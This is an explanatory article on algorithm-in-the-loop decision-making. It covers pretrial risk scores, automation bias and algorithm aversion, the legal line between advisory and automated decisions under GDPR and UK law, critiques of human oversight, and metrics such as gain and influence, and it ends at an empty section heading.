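# Algorithm-in-the-loop decision-making: how algorithmic advice changes human decisions in courts, newsrooms, forecasting and hiring

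## What an algorithm-in-the-loop system is

In an algorithm-in-the-loop system, an algorithm informs a person who makes the final decision. The algorithm may supply a risk score, a ranking, a forecast or a recommendation, and the person may be a judge, an editor, a sales planner or a recruiter. Green and Chen (2019) introduced the term in *Disparate Interactions*. They argued that researchers should study how the algorithm affects the person's decision, because most earlier work had studied the algorithm alone. Their main example was the American pretrial hearing, which is still the easiest example to follow.

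### A pretrial hearing

When the police arrest someone in the United States, a court has to decide whether that person will wait for trial in jail or at home. Release may depend on bail, money that the defendant deposits as a guarantee of returning. The judge weighs the defendant's liberty against the chance that a free defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime, and does not rule on guilt at this stage. APPR, which publishes guidance for courts on pretrial decisions, cites the Supreme Court's holding that liberty is the norm and detention before trial the exception. It adds that most people whom courts release return to court and stay out of trouble.

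In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe such hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they ran a field trial from 2017 to 2019. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had a job and family there. The prosecutor sometimes added details of the arrest or the criminal record. In about half the cases, the judge also received a printout from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. The printout contained separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, and a recommendation, together with the age and criminal history behind the scores. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation when choosing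 between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

The PSA is a risk assessment, a statistical estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. Developers usually build one by collecting records of past defendants, noting who missed court or had a new arrest, and fitting a model that gives each item in the record a weight. The PSA uses nine items, age and eight from criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. Dozens of American jurisdictions were giving it to judges as of June 2026. New York City has its own tool with eight factors. CJA, the agency that runs it, announced in *Updating the Data* (March 2026) that it had refreshed the court-appearance rates the tool is based on.

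*Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* covers 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts. In the group with the lowest risk score for missing court, 90% of defendants appeared, compared with 48.5% in the highest group. The tool therefore separates defendants by risk quite well, but a judge who assumes that everyone with the top score will miss court is wrong about almost half of them.

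A second gap is that a pretrial risk score estimates what will happen if the court releases someone without cash bail, but does not measure what an intervention would change, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score*. Two defendants can have the same score even though bail would keep one out of trouble and make no difference to the other, or make things worse, so the judge has to estimate the effect of bail in each case.

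### The parts of the chain

*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) presents the process as a sequence from data to algorithm to recommendation to human to decision. Each step can go wrong separately.

The model's output is an estimate of something specific, which may not be quite what the decision-maker cares about. Pretrial models, for example, predict arrests because arrests are in the records, while the judge cares about crimes. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium, gives future arrest as an example of a poor and potentially biased proxy.

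There are many ways to present the output to the judge. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts from merging the three PSA scores into one, and requires every report to include the person's result on each of the nine factors. Although the name doesn't affect the scores, APPR prefers the term "pretrial assessment" to "risk assessment" because it thinks talk of failure reinforces the assumption that people will fail.

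How the person weighs the output is the hardest part to observe. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, split it into two steps. First the judge estimates the defendant's risk. Then the judge balances that estimate against other things, such as the harm that jail does to someone who may be innocent. Decisions in a government loan programme have the same structure, with the risk of default balanced against the aim of helping low-income applicants. The score may change the second step too, although supporters of risk assessments assume that it only improves the first. A judge who has just read a risk score may start to give risk more weight, which would change policy without a legislature's approval.

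The human then makes a decision, which is usually much coarser than the advice. For example, a judge given a risk score on a six-point scale chooses between a signature bond and cash bail.

People in an organisation choose the tool, decide which staff will run it, and write the local framework that turns its scores into recommendations. The PSA's scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework, so two defendants with identical scores can receive different recommendations. The organisation also gives an official account of what the tool is for. California Courts, in the public handout *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, assures readers that the score is only part of what a judge considers and that a judge always makes the final decision. Finding out how much the score matters in the courtroom requires observation.

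### Green and Chen's definition and the human-in-the-loop contrast

*Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020), a two-page paper, defines these systems as processes that use algorithmic aids "to enhance human decision making". The quoted phrase describes their purpose, so a system whose advice makes decisions worse is still an algorithm-in-the-loop system. The reason for studying such a system is to find out whether its advice makes decisions better or worse.

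The term "algorithm-in-the-loop" reverses an older one, "human-in-the-loop", which computer scientists mostly used for systems in which people help a computer do its task better. People label photographs so that a model can learn from them, correct its errors, or review the cases where its output is least certain. They also help with material that computers handle poorly, such as information that isn't organized in rows and columns, but the computer produces the final output. In an algorithm-in-the-loop system, the computer helps a person make a decision. At a pretrial hearing, for example, an algorithm can help a judge by finding patterns in thousands of past cases, which is difficult for people, but the judge makes the decision.

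The contrast is useful, but writers don't use the terms consistently. Many now call any system with a person involved in its decisions "human-in-the-loop". *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to a practitioner who oversees an algorithm's recommendations and makes the final decision, a description that also fits the judge in Dane County. Others have adopted Green and Chen's perspective but changed the label, as *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) does with "AI-in-the-loop human decision making". The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) keeps both original terms and the contrast between them. Readers who meet any of these terms should check who makes the final decision and whose performance the researchers measured.

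Engineers had already used the term "algorithm-in-the-loop", as Green and Chen acknowledge in a footnote. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop with Plant Model Simulation*, Yan, Kao and Barrera (2010) used it for a method of testing the software that controls a vehicle's transmission. Engineers run the control algorithm against a simulated engine, transmission and vehicle before trying it on real hardware. The two uses share only the name, since no one in the engineering test takes advice from the algorithm.

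*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason for leaving the final decision to a person even when a model predicts better: regulations and ethical principles require humans to remain accountable for consequential choices. Whether the law treats a particular arrangement as automated is a separate question.

### Why the decision is what to evaluate

The framework's central claim is that an accurate and fair model does not guarantee accurate and fair decisions. As an invented example, suppose a model gives the same low risk score to 100 defendants in each of two groups, and the score is accurate because 10 people in each group would miss court. The model recommends releasing all 200. A judge follows the recommendation for everyone in the first group but overrides it, meaning departs from it, for 30 people in the second. The judge therefore detains 30 more people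 in the second group, at least 20 of whom would have returned to court. Testing the model would not reveal this problem, because the judge's overrides caused it.

The Computing Community Consortium's workshop report points out that a model that fails a fairness test need not leave people worse off, because the human judgment they would otherwise face has biases too. The report cites a case in which algorithmic screening of résumés reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates. A tool's statistics alone are therefore not enough reason to reject or adopt it. Evaluating the tool requires comparing the decisions people make with its advice to those they make without it. Green and Chen propose accuracy, reliability and fairness as the criteria.

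They call the model's own accuracy and fairness "of only indirect concern", which is a little strong. In their first experiment, lay participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, though worse than the score alone, so a good part of the model's quality did carry over into their predictions. It is safer to say that a model's statistics are necessary evidence but establish very little by themselves.

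The claim rests on a broader idea about technology, that one can assess it only in relation to the places where people make and use it. Suchman, Blomberg and colleagues (1999) started from this premise in *Reconstructing technologies as social practice*, which looked back on two decades of research into how people design and use technology in their daily work. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, their second paper of 2019, Green and Chen give it as their reason for refusing to treat a risk assessment simply as a statistical tool.

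The PSA used the same scoring formula in Dane County and in the four Utah counties that Imai, Shin and colleagues studied, but judges made their decisions under different conditions. In Dane County, the judge read the PSA printout at a hearing, where lawyers could mention the defendant's job or family. In the Utah counties, there was no hearing, and nobody spoke for the defendant. The judge logged into an online system and decided from a file: the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history the judge chose to look up, and in some cases the PSA. A score of 5 probably didn't carry the same weight in both settings.

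### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two tendencies come up constantly in research on advice from machines, and they seem to contradict each other.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss problems it does not flag. The idea comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned them that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges always were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while the other students missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's instructions conflicted with the gauges or the map, and students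 followed them 3.92 times on average. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against about 84.

Expertise offers only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

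Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when the algorithm is more accurate than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who isn't bothered by picking a slow route but stops trusting the satellite navigation when it picks the same one. In the paper's first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more rounds. Across five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

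Both can be true of people partly because they concern different moments. The admissions officers made one deliberate choice about whom to rely on, with the model's mistakes fresh in mind. Skitka's students were busy and had the aid in front of them the whole time. People can also think poorly of a machine and still obey it. The students estimated their aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a mostly nursing sample reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. So a judge who often overrides a tool may still rely on it too much in the remaining cases.

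People's willingness to use AI also depends on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis which concluded that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and resist it otherwise. MIT Sloan (2025) gives stock forecasting as an example of a task for which people readily use AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools consumer experiments with 76,142 participants, found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that varied considerably by context.

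### Research under other names

Much of the research on newsrooms and forecasting predates Green and Chen's term or does not use it. Attempts to predict reoffending statistically date to the 1920s, according to the workshop report, and Dietvorst and his co-authors start their history with Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts with formulas. Newsroom researchers have mostly watched editors and reporters at work with audience figures on their screens, and have described them in the vocabulary of sociology. Forecasting researchers call it "judgmental adjustment" when a planner changes a number the software produced. Green and Chen cite two such studies from the 1990s. In one of them, published in 1999, Paul Goodwin and Robert Fildes asked whether providing a statistical forecast improves accuracy, the same question that algorithm-in-the-loop researchers asked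 twenty years later.

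## How advisory algorithms differ from automated ones

An advisory algorithm's output takes effect only through a person's decision, while an automated algorithm's output takes effect without anyone having to act. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the output would still take effect if the person did nothing. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used in Dane County is advisory because its recommendation has no effect unless a judge makes a decision. Bank software that blocks suspicious card payments is automated, even if staff can unblock them, because a payment stays blocked unless someone intervenes.

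### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026) give an exact version of this test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and they can prevent, change or override them. By these definitions, the judge is in the loop and the bank's staff are on the loop.

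Engineers have long ranked automation on a scale from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. Baum and Laux point to two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If the person has fallen asleep, the computer acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

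Someone on the loop may watch the system live, review its logs every week, or set limits on it in advance. Only someone watching live can change a decision as the system makes it. A weekly review may improve later decisions, but it comes too late for a person the system has already refused, unless the office holds all its decisions until someone has reviewed them.

Whether an algorithm is advisory or automated has to be judged separately for each kind of decision. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver's control differs across these decisions, so it isn't useful to ask whether the car as a whole is automated.

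The question is specifically about the algorithm's output, because doing nothing usually has some consequence anyway. If no judge turns up, for example, the defendant stays in jail whatever the risk score was, so the score has not taken effect.

### Four hard cases

A benefits office might use software that fills in "refuse" before the caseworker opens the file. If the caseworker has to press a button to submit the form, the algorithm is advisory, because an unopened file stays undecided. If the software submits every untouched form at midnight, the decision is automated, even though the caseworker sees the same screen. Either way, agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing, which is why Green and Chen included pre-filled answers among the designs they tested.

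Some agencies require staff to write down their reasons and get a supervisor's approval before they override a recommendation. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate, and cites the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its screening tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. A tool with such a rule is still advisory if nothing happens until a worker acts. But overriding it takes more work than agreeing, so a busy worker with mild doubts will probably agree. Requiring a sentence of reasons for either choice would remove the imbalance but add paperwork. If supervisors often refuse overrides, they are making the final decisions, and researchers should study their behaviour.

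A reviewer who has to approve 2,400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 12 seconds for each. If every case waits for the reviewer's click, the algorithm is advisory. Baum and Laux explicitly count a compulsory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become. If each case goes out after 12 seconds unless the reviewer vetoes it, the decision is automated. I would be surprised if the two arrangements produced very different decisions, though the test classifies them differently.

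A ranked list is the hardest case to classify, because it can be advisory for some applicants and, in effect, automated for the rest. Suppose a recruiter receives 300 applications ranked by software, reads the top 40, and fills the job. For those 40 people the software is advisory, because nobody gets an interview unless the recruiter acts. The other 260 are rejected although nobody has read their applications. The recruiter chose to stop at 40 but made no decision about any particular person below that point, and the ranking alone determined who was there. A study of how recruiters treat the applications they open would therefore miss most of the rejections. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues more broadly that AI systems often exercise authority before any final decision, for example when an institution turns merit into a score or need into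 a predicted cost.

### When the advice settles the outcome

The test identifies whose act is necessary, but that person's judgment may still make no difference. An organisation can satisfy the test by having someone approve recommendations without considering them. To learn what people would have done with different advice, researchers can give them the same file with different recommendations. If the decision follows the recommendation every time, the algorithm has settled the outcome, even if the organisation calls it advisory.

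The rate of agreement is easier to collect, but it can be misleading because reviewers with the same rate can make different numbers of errors. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and two reviewers each agree with it 98% of the time. The first overrides exactly the 20 wrong recommendations and leaves no errors. The second overrides 20 correct recommendations and accepts all the wrong ones, which leaves 40 errors.

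Advice can also take over more subtly. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have formed the same judgment without the system from people whose judgment depends on it, like a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because software draws them on the image. They count a judge with a risk score as independent, since the judge weighs the score alongside separate legal reasoning. I think that is too generous as a general rule. If the score also shifts the judge's priorities towards risk, as Green and Chen warn, the judge is no longer a fully independent check on it.

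### The legal line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by EU or national law, or has the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

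Article 22 restricts only decisions that are "solely" automated. On a literal reading, one click by a clerk exempts a decision, and Green argues that the rule may therefore encourage organisations to add superficial human review. Regulators have rejected that reading. European data protection authorities require oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that a rubber-stamped decision is still covered. Even so, the rule leaves out most of the systems that worry people. Judges and child welfare workers already make the final decisions, and the restriction does not apply if they give those decisions real thought.

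In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice widened the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

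SCHUFA's score was advice by the test of who has to act, because the lender still had to grant or refuse the loan. It could still be a decision in law. Baum and Laux accept this, and treat the legal meaning of "decision" as separate from their causal question. The Court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must draw on a score for it to count as a decision. In advice research, this is a question about influence, meaning how far the advice moves the judgment, and answering it requires evidence about what lenders do.

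Article 22 still had its original wording in early December 2026, but it may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026, a compromise described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition. It also clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make that exception easier to use. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should have its position in February and that negotiations with the member states can start only then.

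The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The reviewer with 12 seconds per case would probably not count as meaningful human involvement. The Act does not specify what "meaningful" requires, although ministers can add detail through regulations. It is also more permissive than Article 22, because it lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision and have a person review it. Tighter restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

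The EU's AI Act takes another approach. Baum and Laux read its Article 14, on effective human oversight of high-risk systems, as requiring someone who is prepared and able to intervene. They argue that this may protect people better than a reviewer who must sign off on every decision and approves them all. That seems right to me where the overseer has time to notice a problem, but wrong where the harm is immediate, as when someone is jailed by mistake over a weekend and the case is reviewed only on Monday.

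### The case for a human decision

One reason to leave the final decision to a person is that some cases don't fit the data. Suppose a defendant missed two court dates because of a long stay in hospital. A formula that counts missed dates will treat this defendant like someone who ran away, while a judge can ask what happened. Green describes this as the standard argument for discretion in public services: rules give consistency, but officials constantly meet situations that the rule-makers did not foresee.

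Many decisions also have aims besides accurate prediction. No amount of data on missed court dates determines how much a defendant's liberty is worth.

Due process is a separate argument because it concerns how the authorities treat someone as well as what they decide. People facing a serious decision should know about it, see the grounds for it, and be able to answer them. An automated system can deny them all of this if nobody tells them it exists. A human decision-maker doesn't guarantee a fair hearing, but the person affected can at least try to persuade them.

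Advisory and automated algorithms also differ in who is accountable for the decision. People can appeal a judge's ruling, managers supervise caseworkers, and voters can remove some officials. If a formula makes the decision, responsibility is spread among the people who wrote, sold, bought and deployed it.

### Green's case against relying on it

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green objects that nearly all of them rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the evidence suggests that people can't.

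Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk assessments, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Explaining an algorithm's output has not reliably helped, and can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

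Green thinks these failures have a structural cause. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. Policymakers also want both the consistency of a rule and the flexibility of discretion, without explaining how to get both. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would keep their discretion.

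The most serious criticism of human oversight is that it makes bad systems easier to defend. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, the service said the algorithm was only a "second opinion".

Two older ideas describe how this affects the person in the middle. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, used "moral buffer" for the distance that a computer interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions. Someone who confirms a recommendation may feel that the computer made the choice, and so take less care over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person who had little control over a system gets the blame for its failure. The term refers to the front of a car,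 which crumples to protect the passengers. In a similar way, blaming the nearest employee protects the technology and its owners. Both can happen to the same person, who feels less responsible for a decision and then gets more of the blame when it goes wrong.

Green's account of a wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the crumple zone. Police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. The officers did do a poor job, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief had acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

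### Replies

Green's evidence is mostly about whether people improve an algorithm's predictions, so it counts more against some of the four reasons for having a human decide than against others. It is strong evidence against the hope that a person will spot errors. It is much weaker against the argument from aims beyond prediction, because a judge who forecasts worse than a formula may still be the right person to decide what risk is acceptable. Green would answer that the score distorts this judgment too, and some experiments support that. But this is a reason to change how and when judges see the score, or to withhold it, not a reason to let the formula decide.

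Green does not want full automation either. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. This would address the crumple-zone problem better than any change to the interface, because the leaders who choose the system would have to justify that choice publicly.

The results also vary. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the person and improve it where the AI was not. This is roughly what one would expect if people improve decisions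 when they know something the system doesn't and worsen them otherwise.

Better design may also help. Green mentions asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the advice, which has improved results in some experiments. Baum and Laux suggest showing where the person disagrees with an independent benchmark, and having someone who isn't involved in the individual cases look for patterns across them. This reviewer could notice, for example, that a caseworker has not overridden a recommendation in six months. Baum and Laux say these measures reduce the problem but don't remove it.

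I think there is a good case for having a person decide when the decision involves a choice between values or depends on facts the algorithm lacks, and the person has the time and authority to act on them. The case is weak when the person's only job is to catch mistakes in predictions that the algorithm makes better than they do. Many policies on human oversight don't distinguish between these situations.

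### Is "loop" the wrong word?

Wilson and colleagues object to all "loop" terms. The metaphor comes partly from control engineering, where a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller sends an instruction to a motor or valve, and the sensor then detects the result. An engineer can add a person to this loop. Decision systems usually have no such loop. Information about a loan applicant comes from many places, somebody makes a decision, and the decision does not routinely go back to those places.

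They also note that in everyday speech, "keeping someone in the loop" means keeping them informed, without expecting them to do anything. A company can use the phrase to suggest control when it is offering only information. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also object to saying that the computer is in the loop instead of the person, because this still implies that there is a loop and treats many different arrangements as if they were the same. They accept the word for systems that learn from people's corrections as they go, but point out that those loops are meant for learning, not oversight.

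This criticism of the name "algorithm-in-the-loop" is mostly fair. Human decisions do sometimes affect later versions of an algorithm. For example, courts' decisions affect which defendants are free to miss a court date, and those records are later used to update the tools. But that takes years, and Green and Chen were not referring to this process. The name also leaves out details a reader needs, such as whether the advice arrives before or after the person has formed a view, and what happens if the person does nothing.

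The framework compares people's decisions with and without the advice, which works just as well when the process isn't a loop. Wilson and colleagues recommend a similar approach, urging readers who come across a "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of it.

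## Measuring what advice does to a decision

In their 2019 experiments, Green and Chen measured how advice changes people's judgments by showing the same defendants to randomly assigned groups of participants, with or without a risk score. Participants estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely each defendant was to miss court or get arrested again after release.

Green and Chen define accuracy as people predicting better with the algorithm than without it. Reliability means that people can tell how well they and the algorithm are performing, and rely on the algorithm accordingly. Fairness means that they respond to the algorithm without bias over race, gender or other sensitive attributes. Green and Chen acknowledge that these three criteria are incomplete, since they don't cover whether an algorithm should be used in a given setting at all.

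### AUC and calibration

One of the two statistics developers usually report about a model is AUC, or "area under the curve", which measures how well the model ranks people. If you pick at random one defendant who violated the terms of release and one who did not, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the first a higher score. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model in Green and Chen's first experiment got 0.67, about the same as tools that American courts use.

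Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it scores at 30% will violate the terms of their release. Researchers often check this separately for each racial group.

A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same, but makes a well-calibrated model's scores too low. A model that gives everyone the average rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank anyone above anyone else. Developers can calculate both measures before a judge sees any scores, so neither shows how judges will use the scores.

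### Scoring predictions

Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated release and 0 if not. This is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If the defendant did not violate release, a prediction of 0% scores 1, 50% scores 0.75 and 100% scores 0. Participants earned a bonus in proportion to their scores.

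Squaring the error gives honest answers the highest expected score. Suppose a participant thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of violating release. Answering 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if not, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Answering 0% has an expected score of 0.70, and answering 50% has 0.75. Someone who believes the chance is q and answers p has an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is highest when p equals q. If the score were 1 minus the size of the error, answering 30% would have an expected score of 0.58 and answering 0% would have 0.70, so participants would do better to exaggerate.

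The scores look more impressive than they are, since anyone can get 0.75 by answering 50% every time. Green and Chen therefore also calculated the gain, which is how far advice moves people from their own level of performance to the algorithm's:

gain = (advised score − unadvised score) / (algorithm's score − unadvised score)

Suppose people average 0.75 alone and 0.78 with advice, and the algorithm averages 0.80. The gain is (0.78 − 0.75) / (0.80 − 0.75) = 0.6. If the algorithm is better than unaided people, a gain above 1 means complementarity, because people with advice did better than both the algorithm and people alone.

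Gain should always be reported with the scores used to calculate it. If people scored 0.80 alone, the algorithm 0.75 and advised people 0.78, the formula would give a gain of 0.4, even though the advice lowered people's scores. It also helps to compare the scores with a simple benchmark. If 30% of defendants violate release, predicting a 30% risk for every defendant scores 0.79, which is higher than the advised people's score in both examples.

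### Influence and deviation

People can improve a lot by using advice a little, or follow it closely and get worse, so researchers also need to measure how much the advice changed their judgments. Green and Chen define influence as

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average judgment without advice, t is the average judgment with advice, and r is the algorithm's figure. If people put a defendant's risk at 0.30 on their own, the algorithm says 0.50, and people who see that figure say 0.42, then I = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. In other words, the advised judgment is 40% their own view and 60% the algorithm's. Influence can fall below 0 if people move away from the advice, or rise above 1 if they overshoot it. Psychologists use a similar measure called "weight of advice".

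The value of c can come from a separate group that never sees the advice, or from the same person's answer before seeing it. A separate group gives only an average, which may differ from what this person would have said. Asking the person first avoids that problem, but committing to an answer may change how they treat the advice. Their first answer may also reflect what they learned from advice on earlier cases. Green and Chen found signs of this, as people's first answers were better than those of a group that never saw any scores.

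Deviation is the person's prediction minus the algorithm's. In the example it is 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08, so people predicted eight percentage points lower than the algorithm.

### Comparing groups

To test fairness, researchers calculate these measures separately for each group of defendants and take the difference. Suppose that for a second group c is again 0.30 and r is 0.50, but the advised estimate is only 0.38. Influence is then 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4, so the influence disparity between the groups is 0.2. The same algorithmic figure raised people's risk estimates by 12 points for the first group and eight for the second. A judge who detained everyone above 40% would therefore detain the first group, at 42%, but release the second, at 38%.

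Deviation is −0.08 for the first group and −0.12 for the second, a disparity of 0.04. A deviation disparity can exist without an influence disparity. Suppose people had put the second group's risk at 0.20 on their own. Moving to 0.38 would then mean an influence of 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6, the same as for the first group. The influence disparity would disappear, but the deviation disparity would still be 0.04. In this case, people would respond equally to the advice but start from different estimates of the two groups' risk, and training them to use the score evenly would not remove that difference.

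Green and Chen calculate influence disparity separately for cases where the algorithm's estimate is higher than participants' own and cases where it is lower. Combining these cases could hide a serious bias. If participants followed only the higher estimates for black defendants and only the lower estimates for white defendants, average influence could be the same for both groups.

### Testing reliability

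Reliability is harder to quantify. Green and Chen used three regressions, which are statistical tests of whether one quantity rises with another. First, they checked whether more confident participants scored better. Second, they checked whether participants rated the algorithm as more accurate when it had been more accurate on the cases they saw. This was possible because each participant saw a different random set of 40 cases, so the algorithm's accuracy varied between participants. Third, they checked whether the algorithm had more influence on the predictions where it scored better.

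This last test is demanding because the score for a single prediction depends partly on luck. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 or 0.51 depending on what the defendant does later, which the participant may have no way of knowing. People who fail the test did not correct the algorithm's errors, but they may not have overlooked any information that would have helped.

### When influence misleads

The influence measure becomes unstable when the algorithm and people roughly agree before any advice is given. If the unadvised judgment c is 0.30 and the algorithm's prediction r is 0.31, an advised judgment of 0.33 gives an influence of 3, and one of 0.27 gives −3, although judgments have barely changed. Green and Chen excluded cases where r and c were less than 0.05 apart, which removed 112 of the 500 defendants in their first experiment. This reduces the instability, but participants answered in steps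 of 10%, so at a gap of 0.05 one step still changes the influence on a single prediction by 2. The exclusion also hides any effect of advice that confirms what someone already thinks, such as making them more confident.

An influence of 0.6, or a given rate of switching to an algorithm's answer, may be good or bad depending on the quality of the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Ten counted following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. That standard gives people credit for relying on advice well even when it only confirmed a correct answer they already had.

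Another ten studies also used the person's first answer. For yes-or-no decisions, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four informative cases:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

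If a person's first answer and the advice agree, the final answer does not show whether the person relied on the advice. When one is right and the other is wrong, two rates describe how the person responds. Suppose someone starts with the wrong answer and gets correct advice 20 times. If they switch to the correct answer 15 times, their rate of correct AI reliance is 75%. Suppose they also start with the right answer and get wrong advice ten times. If they keep their answer four times, their rate of correct self-reliance is 40%. This person usually accepts correct advice but also gives in to wrong advice more than half the time.

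### Relying too much or in the wrong cases

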